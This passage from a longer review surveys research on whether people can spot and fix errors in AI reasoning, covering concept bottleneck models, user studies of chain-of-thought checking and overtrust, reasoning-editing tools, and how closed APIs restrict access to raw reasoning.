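A more troubling possibility is that concept values carry information about more than the concepts they name, which researchers call leakage. If the encoder and predictor are trained together, training favors any encoding that helps the predictor reach the right answer, so the exact concept values can come to contain extra information. A value of 0.62 for "black wing", when 0.58 would describe the wing equally well, might encode something about the beak. A user who replaces 0.62 with 1 corrects the wing but also removes the information about the beak.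 Editing a chain of thought raises similar doubts when the chain doesn't reflect how the language model reached its answer.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the accuracy a model has beyond the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. If perfect knowledge of the concepts would identify 80% of birds and the model identifies 88%, the other eight percentage points must come from other information. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage occurs because training requires each concept's value to contain information about that concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A user who changes the value may therefore change more than the named concept.

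In the extreme case, a model's concept names mean nothing. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that a model can be accurate even when its concept layer consists of random numbers, with each "concept" a random mixture of the image's features. With enough mixtures, the predictor can learn weights that recover the original information, just as enough equations let you solve for several unknowns. So a model's accuracy is no evidence that it uses its concepts as labelled.

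Accurate concepts are no guarantee either. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, covered the parts of a hummingbird that certain concepts describe. The scores for several of those concepts rose when they should have fallen, and two of the four displayed concepts became wrong. The model still named the species correctly, so it probably had another source of information.

Huang and colleagues then replaced concepts with true values and, separately, with false ones. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond little to either. They compared three bird-classification models, each with about 91% concept accuracy. The one that stores each concept as a long list of numbers improved less with true values than the other two. False values also harmed it less than they harmed a model the researchers had trained to keep the internal evidence for each concept together, a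 property they call integrity.

This only loosely fits the idea that poorly organised concepts make edits weaker. The standard model gained the most from true values, although its integrity score was lower than the specially trained model's. Huang and colleagues trained each model only once and say that their test measures how strongly a model responds to edits, not leakage directly.

Leakage doesn't always make edits less effective. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites several leaky designs that respond to corrections at least as well as strict ones. In some of these designs, an edit replaces one rich description of a concept with another and leaves the extra information in place. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless if the model keeps all the relevant information that the concepts miss, and keeps the information about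 each concept in its proper place.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can make a model's predictions worse by any amount, even when the model meets the second of these conditions exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first. This happens because the leaked information stays fixed while the concept changes, and the predictor may respond badly to the new combination.

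They also show that fixing only some of the wrong concepts can do harm even if fixing all of them would help. The invented sparrow model shows how this could happen without any leakage. In one example, a Savannah sparrow has stripes and, unusually, a yellowish eyebrow. The encoder misses both, giving −0.1 for the chest, 0.5 for the throat and −0.5 for the eyebrow. The total is −0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.3, so the answer is right because one mistake offsets the other. If a user correctly sets the eyebrow to +1, the total falls to −0.2 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.7, which makes the answer wrong. If the user also sets the chest to +1, the total is 0.5 and the answer is right again.

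People also correct only some of the concepts. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' bird task saw six concepts per photograph and made about one edit. Some models have hundreds of concepts. Verghese and colleagues found that training a model to do well once every concept is correct did not reliably prevent individual corrections from increasing the error along the way. Adding a penalty whenever one more correction increased the error made these increases much rarer and smaller. The corrections in these tests were always true, as with Koh and colleagues' oracle.

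Leakage is unlikely to explain why editing helped so little in Bogani and colleagues' experiments. They trained the predictor on true concept values, so it could not learn clues hidden in the encoder's output, and participants' edits entered the sum directly. However, the boxes hid how strongly the model had detected each concept, and a click always set the value to fully present or fully absent. A participant could therefore see two birds with identical boxes but different answers, as the instructions warned.

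### When the user does not know the right value

Some concepts are hard for people to judge. In Bogani and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently marked which concepts were present, and they agreed on 90% of judgements for the birds but only 74% for the emails. So some edits counted as changing a correct judgement about an email to a wrong one may have been reasonable disagreements about, say, whether a message has an "operational tone".

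In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) replaced the oracle's judgements with those of real people. They asked 89 online workers to describe two bird photographs each, covering 28 features such as wing colour and tail shape. For each feature, the workers chose the options they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each was, giving 4,984 judgements in total. The workers did not see a model or choose what to correct. The researchers inserted the workers' answers into concept models afterwards, so the experiment tests how good the values people supply are, but not whether people would notice an error.

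Most people's stated confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well, though a few people's was far off. The match looks better than it otherwise would because many answers were easy zeros, for colours such as purple that few birds have. On average, people gave likely options too high a probability and unlikely ones too low, often rounding to 100 or 0. Some of these errors may not be real, because the researchers judged the answers against typical values for the species, and a particular bird can differ.

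Putting the human values into the models corrected some wrong answers but also made some right answers wrong. The models had trouble with uncertainty in general. In tests with simulated users, models trained only on definite yes-or-no labels gained much less from edits when the users were unsure.

Vague answers also caused problems. An older set of bird labels records only whether the person was guessing, probably right or definitely right. Accuracy after editing sometimes changed dramatically with the number that Collins and colleagues substituted for "probably". It also depended on how they spread the doubt across the possible answers. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over every shape discards that information.

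Training the models on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss if the labels were not too vague, but some of the workers' judgements still made the answers worse. A yes-or-no box like the ones in the sparrow experiment doesn't let a user express doubt. If she can't see a wing, she can only keep the model's value or replace it with a guess, which the predictor treats as certain.

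## Can people find the errors in a language model's written reasoning?

In the bird experiment, people changed only a third of the wrong concepts, even though each concept was a yes-or-no question about a photograph. A chain of thought is harder to check because the reader has to notice that a sentence is false or that a necessary one is missing.

Several experiments have tested whether people can find errors in a model's reasoning when they can read it but not edit it. These experiments estimate how often readers catch real errors and how often they flag correct steps as wrong, and the benefit of editing depends on both rates. Readers caught most errors in short arithmetic but often overlooked missing steps. When they couldn't check an answer themselves, they accepted about half of the wrong ones.

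### Slips in school arithmetic

The most encouraging results come from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 125 undergraduates each checked ten worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. Every solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Anyone who can convert inches to feet can work out that the answer is 50 and find the faulty step.

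Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly. Three other groups saw the same steps in interactive displays, which they could move through but not edit. They judged 80.6% correctly with colour-coded text that appeared one step at a time, 82.5% with lines of simple code, and 85.6% with a diagram linking the quantities. The gap was wider for identifying the faulty step, which users would also need to do to edit the reasoning. Students identified it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 79.3% to 85.2% of the time with the interactive displays.

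All three displays reliably beat plain text. They also kept a summary of the problem's numbers next to the steps, so interactivity may not explain the improvement. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, naming the faulty step and response time. This is probably a copying error, but the results of the separate comparisons with plain text do differ across the three measures.

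A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. Each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment hardly tested for false alarms.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, mixed sound and flawed reasoning more evenly. Their 50 participants checked solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. The researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Each participant checked one problem in six formats:

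- **Direct answer:** the model answers without being asked to reason.
- **Plain steps:** the model thinks step by step.
- **Majority vote:** the model writes five chains, and the reader sees one that reached the most common answer.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Least-to-Most:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
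- **Buffer of Thoughts:** the model fills in a general template taken from earlier solutions.

| Format | Preferred overall | Faulty step found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

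Plain steps did best on both measures, but each format received at most 50 judgements, split between sound and flawed versions. The false-alarm rates for plain steps and Plan-and-Solve are consistent with 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 judgements, so the two may differ by only three mistakes. The gap in finding the faulty step is harder to attribute to chance, since 95.5% is consistent with 21 successes in 22 attempts.

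The design may also have made errors easier to spot. Participants saw the same problem solved six times, so a wrong number could stand out against the other versions. The researchers also tested the formats somewhat differently, planting errors in the factual problems only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts.

On another problem, Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement was only modest, between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Someone with little time to edit would need to know which step matters most, and these participants often disagreed about it.

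### Formats people like and formats that work

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them check the reasoning, but their evidence is mixed. Plan-and-Solve was the overall favourite with 13 votes, and plain steps got 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, people most often chose plain steps (16 votes), and errors were in fact easiest to detect in that format.

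Least-to-Most is a better example of the mismatch. More people chose it than any other format for locating errors and for evaluating the reasoning critically. People found 90.5% of the faulty steps in it, but they also raised more false alarms than with any other format. Splitting a solution into many small questions may give readers more places to suspect a mistake.

Preference and performance mostly agreed in the experiment by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, where the diagram scored highest for both satisfaction and accuracy. In Schröppel's experiment, people liked the linked steps better but judged answers no more accurately with them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects the claims in an AI system's answers about research papers to evidence. People examined the answers more critically with it but rated it less usable than the ordinary version, perhaps because it had many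 features and they had little time to learn them. Designers who choose displays by user preference could easily reject one that makes people examine answers more critically.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Some errors are much harder to spot than an arithmetic mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 online workers each read one model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and short description was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains of thought intact and altered the others to include a contradiction, an invented detail or an omission. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

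Participants flagged 69.0% of the reasoning chains with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains without errors, so probably only about a quarter of readers noticed the missing step. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the page, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. Being able to edit the existing sentences doesn't give them that knowledge.

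Omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in reasoning that six models had produced without planted flaws, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. Some may have been harmless, because writers often leave out steps that seem too obvious to state. When asked to check the planted errors, the models had the same trouble as people. With a prompt aimed at omissions, a model caught 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound chains.

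People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Readers who agreed with the model's verdict also flagged fewer errors, but the experiment cannot show whether agreement made them less careful or finding errors made people disagree.

Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50.4% of reasoning chains with hedged wording such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with phrases such as "without doubt". These rates seem to include chains without errors, so part of the decline could be fewer false alarms. Self-reported trust hardly changed with the wording, so a company that monitored only trust ratings would miss the drop in error reports.

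*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single sentence about certainty affected whether people accepted a model's answer. The researchers gave 68 people six simple factual questions, each with a model's answer and reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, 91% with no such statement, and 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt. The researchers assigned these statements without regard to whether the reasoning was sound.

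Acceptance also fell from 94% with sound reasoning to 86% with flawed reasoning. This shows that people react to bad reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether they catch wrong answers. In the paper's example, the model's answer that Miami is not on the West Coast is correct, and the flawed reasoning reaches the same answer after placing Miami in California. Rejecting that answer means rejecting a true statement because of a bad argument for it. This caution would be sensible with an unfamiliar question, but most people can check where Miami is.

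### Answers that readers cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had to depend on the explanation. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew the basic subjects, but most could not solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning is visible, had produced the answers, and none of the errors were planted. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

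Five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

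In the paper's figures, people who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The abstract claims that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but that claim better fits the argument written in favour of the answer, which raised acceptance of both. Even so, the traces did little to protect readers, who accepted more than half of the wrong answers and did only ten percentage points better than guessing.

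When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they were more likely to accept the answer but less likely to judge it correctly. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People also found the one-sided arguments helpful more often than the real traces (83.0% against 56.5%), although a different model had written those arguments after R1 had answered.

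Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied people solving problems with an AI system's help, which is closer to ordinary use. They gave 559 people ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, and a chatbot that answered five of them correctly. The model again made the errors itself. People could check an answer by working through the question, though many would find that hard.

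People who saw only the chatbot's answer got 6.18 questions right on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11, and those who saw a full trace got 5.46. The full-trace group also used a different model, chosen because its full reasoning was available, and had to press a button to see the model's answer. Either difference could have lowered the group's score.

The comparison between the answer and the summary is fairer because both groups used GPT-5. Seeing the summary raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale but did not raise the number of correct answers. People in all three groups thought they had got about eight questions right, so the full-trace group, which scored the lowest, overestimated the most. Participants estimated how well they did with the AI's help, not how accurate the AI was, so their estimates don't directly measure overtrust in the AI.

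People's descriptions of what they did help explain the scores. About 35% of those who saw full traces and 28% of those who saw summaries relied on the chatbot as their main source of answers. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer before comparing it with the chatbot's. Another tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and at least one of them asked the chatbot for something shorter.

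### When the reader knows something the model does not

To add facts that a system lacks, people have to keep those facts in mind while they read a fluent argument that leaves them out. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people who played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the right decision than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

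Participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. In the first half of the study, when the AI was the better judge, showing its reasoning made people follow it slightly more and modestly improved their decisions. In the second half, their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but only 16.2 and 15.0 points for the other two groups. Differences in the groups' initial accuracy may explain part of that gap.

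Long reasoning had almost the same effect as brief reasoning, so many participants may have responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content. The text appeared at 20 words a second, about five times as fast as most adults read. Participants also had no way to give the AI the missing rating. Chen and colleagues suggest testing systems that let people interrupt the reasoning to ask whether the AI has considered a fact they know. An editable trace would allow this, if the user still thought the fact was important enough to add.

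### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided reasoning persuades people too easily, a system could also show them the case against its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, at 46.9%. They also accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. Their overall accuracy was the same as that of people who saw reasoning traces, but they made the more dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer, less often.

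The paper describes this as the only format that improved on the bare answer in both respects, but in its table the summaries did too, by a smaller amount. The advantage over the bare answer is about seven wrong answers in every hundred. Each group had 25 people, so chance could explain the difference.

The benefit also depended on what readers knew. People who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with both arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who could not solve it did about as well with both arguments (56.7%) as with a trace (58.9%). When people said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 61.5% of the time with both arguments and 80.0% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is plausible, since a reader with some knowledge can weigh two arguments, while a clever objection may make an expert doubt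 a correct judgement.

There is also evidence that arguments on both sides can sway people who need no help with the question. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by language models shifted the ratings, whether they supported the answer, opposed it or did both. A weak objection that sounds convincing could therefore lead a reader to reject a right answer. For someone about to edit a trace, though, the objections would at least suggest where to look.

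### Longer traces and stronger models

Much of the difference between these results comes from whether readers could check a step against something they already knew. Readers can find the error in the bathroom problem using what is on the screen or what they already know. A reader who can't solve a physics exam problem may have no way to tell a correct use of a formula from a plausible misuse. Researchers also planted errors that were meant to be findable, while a model's own errors can run through a whole argument without any single step looking wrong.

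Whether people find errors also depends on whether they are asked to look for them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues and *Critical or Compliant?* asked participants whether each piece of reasoning contained an error. Ordinary users get no such prompt, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people rarely checked a language model's output systematically. People therefore probably detect a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in these experiments. But a warning doesn't make up for missing knowledge. The people judging exam answers knew that their pay depended on spotting wrong answers, and they still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

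Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in the output of a good model. Suppose a user reads 100 traces, ten of which leave out a necessary step, and she performs like the average reader in *Critical or Compliant?* She would flag about four of the ten flawed traces and 14 of the 90 sound ones. If she edited every trace she flagged, more than three-quarters of those edits would be to sound reasoning. At the much better rates that Lim and colleagues found for plain steps, she would flag nine or ten of the flawed traces and about seven sound ones.

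Longer reasoning is even harder to check. The undergraduates took about a minute to check four to seven steps of arithmetic. Just reading a 5,000-word trace takes about 20 minutes at an ordinary speed. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of the formats tested, although those traces were the most useful for training other models. Models produce these traces while working out an answer, and nothing in that process requires the text to be easy for people to follow.

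Summaries are easier to read than the actual trace, and Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show users something like a summary instead. But summaries leave steps out on purpose, so when a necessary step is missing, the reader can't tell whether the model skipped it or it was left out of the summary, and omissions were already the errors that people found hardest to notice.

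The exam experiment is the closest of these to a user reading the reasoning of a model that knows more than she does, because it combined raw traces, hard problems and the model's own mistakes. Its readers judged about 60% of the answers correctly. Stronger models make fewer mistakes that a student can spot in a minute, such as a wrong unit conversion, so their remaining errors will probably look more like those in the exam answers. A reader can still look for contradictions and check statements about her own circumstances, such as her budget or what her client asked for. The hiring managers knew a fact of this kind, but the reasoning they read made them less inclined to use it.

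## What happens when people can edit a language model's reasoning?

Someone who finds an error in a read-only reasoning trace can reject the answer or write a new prompt. Researchers have built tools that let users edit the reasoning instead, and people who tried them generally liked them and felt more in control. There is much less evidence that these tools help people catch errors. In the one experiment whose questions had right answers, more than half of the participants did not recognize a mistake in either of the two wrong solutions they saw.

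### How an edit reaches the model

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and all the earlier text influences what comes next. Software that controls that text can change a sentence of the model's reasoning and have the model continue from the new version.

The result of an edit depends partly on how much of the old text the software keeps. Suppose a model is calculating the area of the bathroom from the arithmetic experiment, which is 60 inches wide and 120 inches long. It writes in step 2 that 60 inches is 6 feet, in step 3 that 120 inches is 10 feet, and in step 4 that the area is 60 square feet. A user corrects step 2 to 5 feet. If the software deletes everything after step 2, the model works out the rest again and should get 50 square feet. If the software keeps steps 3 and 4, the model reads the corrected width followed by an area calculated from the old one,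 and it may repeat the old answer.

Hippo, the tree-shaped editor that Pang and colleagues built, keeps the later text unchanged when a user edits an earlier step. It gets a complete chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, divides it into topics and subtopics. When the user finishes editing, Hippo puts the whole edited text where R1's own thinking would normally go, and R1 then writes an answer. A user who changes an assumption near the top of the tree therefore has to find and change the branches that depend on it.

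In Schröppel's system, the user comments on a step, and the software keeps the steps before it, adds the comment, and has the model generate the rest again. This removes the conclusions based on a mistake only if the user comments on the step where the mistake was made. Someone who notices that 60 square feet looks too large might comment on step 4, and the faulty conversion in step 2 would stay in the text as if she had approved it. This is a realistic risk, since the undergraduates who checked arithmetic in plain text were worse at naming the faulty step than at judging whether a solution was correct.

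### Which models allow it

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, can edit its reasoning in any of these ways. They don't need their own hardware. Pang and colleagues, for example, used R1 through a hosting company. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, which gives full access to its reasoning text, according to a user in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

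The main closed services don't allow such edits. Developers who use Claude through its API, the interface for other companies' programs, never receive the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, they can get a summary, though recent models omit it unless the developer asks for it. The API returns the full reasoning in encrypted form. When a program sends back the result of a tool such as a web search, it must include the encrypted reasoning without editing or rearranging it. Since Claude 4.6, the API has also rejected requests in which the developer writes the opening of Claude's reply, which was another way to steer the rest of it.

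OpenAI likewise offers summaries and returns the reasoning itself only in a form that developers cannot read. From GPT-6.2 onwards, if a developer edits part of the conversation that comes before a piece of reasoning, the API removes that reasoning and the model continues without it. Gemini returns its reasoning as encrypted "thought signatures". Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to send these back unchanged, and a request that omits a required one produces an error.

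Anthropic's newest models also check the text around the reasoning. If a developer changes an earlier message, the system's instructions or its list of tools, the request fails unless the developer has agreed to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this is a defence against distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print an encrypted passage by editing the conversation before it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers also have legitimate reasons to change earlier messages.

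Users of closed services can still correct a model's reasoning indirectly, by asking for numbered steps in the answer and objecting to one of them. OpenAI also lets developers send instructions while a response is running. But a reasoning model that receives a correction will usually think again before it replies, and the user cannot see or edit that new thinking. Editing a summary of the reasoning achieves even less. A separate model writes Claude's summaries, and the model that did the thinking never receives them.

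### Correcting steps in arithmetic

Schröppel's comparison of linked steps with an ordinary chain of thought most directly tests whether people can repair a language model's reasoning. In both groups, participants who thought one of the four solutions was wrong commented on the step they considered faulty, received a new version and judged it too. The best-performing quarter of participants earned a bonus.

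The model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the errors itself. It solves about 95% of the problems in the collection the four came from, so the two it got wrong were among the few that are difficult even for this model.

Someone who accepted all four solutions would have judged half of them correctly, and neither group did much better (62% with linked steps, 68% with an ordinary chain). Only 13 of the 37 people with linked steps recognized a mistake in at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with an ordinary chain. These figures imply that people with linked steps spotted roughly a quarter to a third of the wrong solutions, and the other group between a third and just over half.

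Schröppel also measured how often people's comments led the model to a correct answer. Among those who had recognized at least one mistake, the average success rate was 36% with linked steps and 60% with an ordinary chain. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 13 people in one group and 24 in the other, only a very large difference was likely to be. The averages leave out everyone who missed the mistakes in both wrong solutions. If those people count as having corrected nothing, the success rates fall to at most 13% and 33%.

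The results don't show why some corrections failed. Some people may have written mistaken comments, and the model may have ignored or misinterpreted good ones.

The linked steps did no better, which is surprising because Schröppel designed them for checking. Each step restates the facts it needs, and clicking a step highlights the earlier steps it relies on. The format made the responses about three times as long without making the model less accurate. Some of the extra length was hidden markup, but the reasoning was also wordier, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure.

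Both groups gave high trust ratings, although half of the solutions they first saw were wrong. Most people with linked steps had missed both wrong solutions, so they had little reason to give a lower rating. This looks like overtrust, but nobody asked participants how many answers they thought were right. Schröppel also points out that low-stakes maths problems are a poor setting for studying trust.

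The study also excluded 36 people who had copied text from the problems or solutions at least twice, to stop participants from using outside tools. That makes sense in an experiment about reading, but people may do better in ordinary use, where they can reasonably check a doubtful solution by pasting it into another program.

### Editing advice about everyday dilemmas

Hippo is meant for questions whose answers depend on the user's circumstances. If someone asks where to travel for spring break, R1's reasoning might include a question about the budget and then an assumption that cheap options are best. Hippo looks for such passages, stops there and prompts the user for an answer. An early version stopped at every branch, but this demanded too much attention, so Pang and colleagues limited the prompts to places where an answer seemed useful.

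They tested Hippo with 16 people, who each used it for one dilemma and an editable plain-text version of the reasoning for the other. One dilemma was about ageing parents who could no longer manage their money but resented help, and the other was about a close friend who kept eating the participant's food without asking. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Editable plain text | Hippo | Statistically significant? |
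|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | Yes |
| Clear layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | Yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes, barely |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | No |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |
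| Would use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | No |

People felt more in control with Hippo than with plain text, even though they could edit the reasoning in both. So the difference must come from Hippo's tree, buttons and questions, or from the novelty of its design. With plain text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, while the others deleted some text or changed nothing. One of them said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

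With Hippo, all 16 participants answered questions and added or regenerated some of the reasoning, but they seldom made changes that Hippo had not prompted. One participant saw no need, because the reasoning already "made a lot of sense". Eleven said they rarely or never read the reasoning when they used chatbots.

Answering the questions did let people add facts that the model lacked. One participant mentioned that the friend tended to "gaslight", or make others doubt their own memory, which the model could not have worked out through more reasoning. The new response suggested what to say if the friend did this. After the experiment, a financial analyst used Hippo to consider whether to buy another company and answered its questions about that company's market share and technology.

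Neither dilemma has a right answer, so the study cannot show whether people catch errors or whether their extra confidence was justified. The rise in confidence is also uncertain, because the researchers tested nine ratings and the p-value for this one was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. They also did not check systematically whether the model followed people's feedback. They warn that a user could steer the model towards a harmful answer with biased feedback and end up more confident in it.

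Seven people rated themselves as reading the response more cautiously with Hippo, seven less cautiously, and two reported no difference. One participant said that after working on the reasoning, "I trust the final response to align with my feedback." It is reasonable to expect the response to take the feedback into account, but a response that does so can still contain bad advice. Another participant trusted the model less because it kept asking for confirmation.

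Pang and colleagues considered a comparison with a read-only trace but decided against it, because people would obviously feel more control over text they could edit. But it is far from obvious whether being able to edit the trace would also make people more cautious, or help them notice more bad advice, than only reading it.

### Editing the reasons for a decision

The evidence on the quality of people's work is more encouraging. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for making decisions with the help of long reports. The tool divides the reasoning into eight parts, including the purpose, the assumptions, a comparison of the options and their consequences. The model writes each part for the user to read, so the text is not its private chain of thought. The user can edit each part before the next appears. Each new part uses only the content the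 user has left switched on, which avoids Hippo's problem of old conclusions surviving a correction.

Criticality also searches the report for passages that support or contradict each claim. In the paper's invented example, a student named Marcus is choosing a career with the help of a 290-page report on future jobs. The tool has switched off an assumption about how quickly people can learn technical skills because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. Marcus looks at the chart, decides the assumption should reflect his own situation, and switches it back on. The model will build on his choice whether he knows something about himself that the report cannot contain or is ignoring evidence he dislikes.

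Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote down their reasons each time. Raters who did not know which system a person had used judged the reasons written with Criticality to be better. Participants could also steer and repair the reasoning as it developed, and they often preferred Criticality.

The blind ratings make this stronger evidence than participants' own opinions. However, the two systems differed in much more than editing. Criticality also linked claims to evidence, flagged weak reasoning in colour, ranked the options and wrote a summary for the user to show to colleagues. Any of these features could have improved the written reasons. The system also wrote some of the edits itself, through an "auto-fix" button that proposes new wording the user only has to approve. And a well-argued rationale can still rest on a false statement,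 which is the kind of error oversight is supposed to catch.

### The missing experiment

None of these three experiments compared a group that could edit a trace with a group that could only read the same trace. Bogani and colleagues made that comparison using an image model's concepts and found no reliable difference in accuracy. Their result may not apply to language models. An error in a paragraph is harder to find than a wrongly ticked box, but a person who finds one can explain what is wrong, which they can't do by clicking a box.

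Researchers could test the effects of editing by extending the exam study by Palod and colleagues, in which participants read real traces, earned money for judging the answers correctly and rated their trust in the system at the end. A second group could edit the same traces and receive new answers. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, so researchers could feed the edited versions back to the model that produced them.

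A third group should be able to read the trace and send an ordinary follow-up message, but not edit the trace. A model that answers again will sometimes correct itself by luck, and a user can often explain an error just as well in a message. If this group did as well as the editors, the benefit would come from the second attempt or from explaining the error, and companies would have little reason to make the reasoning editable.

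Researchers would need to record whether people noticed the original error as well as whether the final answer was right, since a vague edit can lead to a correct answer by luck. They would also need to count the right answers that became wrong after people edited the reasoning. Before revealing the results, they could ask each person how many of the final answers were right. If people who could edit the reasoning guessed seven out of eight when only five were right, and people who could only read it guessed more accurately, that would be direct evidence that editing breeds overtrust.

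Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the ones so far. In the exam study, people who read the traces accepted 54% of the wrong answers. If editing reduced this to 44%, then by a standard calculation an experiment would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four wrong answers per person, each group would need almost 100 people, and probably more, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group. Schröppel had about 40, who each saw only two wrong solutions.

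A realistic error rate would require even more judgements. People who discover that half of a system's answers are wrong may become unusually suspicious, and a good model makes far fewer mistakes. If only one answer in ten were wrong, each group would have to judge about 3,900 answers to produce the same 390 judgements of wrong ones. Researchers could run this experiment now with an open-weight model. To run it on the raw reasoning of Claude, GPT or Gemini, they would need the companies' cooperation, because outsiders cannot read or change that reasoning.

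## Does reviewing and editing an agent's plan prevent its mistakes?

Even users of closed services can often edit an agent's plan before the agent acts. In an experiment with 248 people, editing did not reliably change how often the agent succeeded, even though plans are short and written in plain language, which should make mistakes easy to catch. Editing repaired a few bad plans but damaged some good ones. Agents also made many of their mistakes after the user had approved the plan.

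### One task from plan to answer

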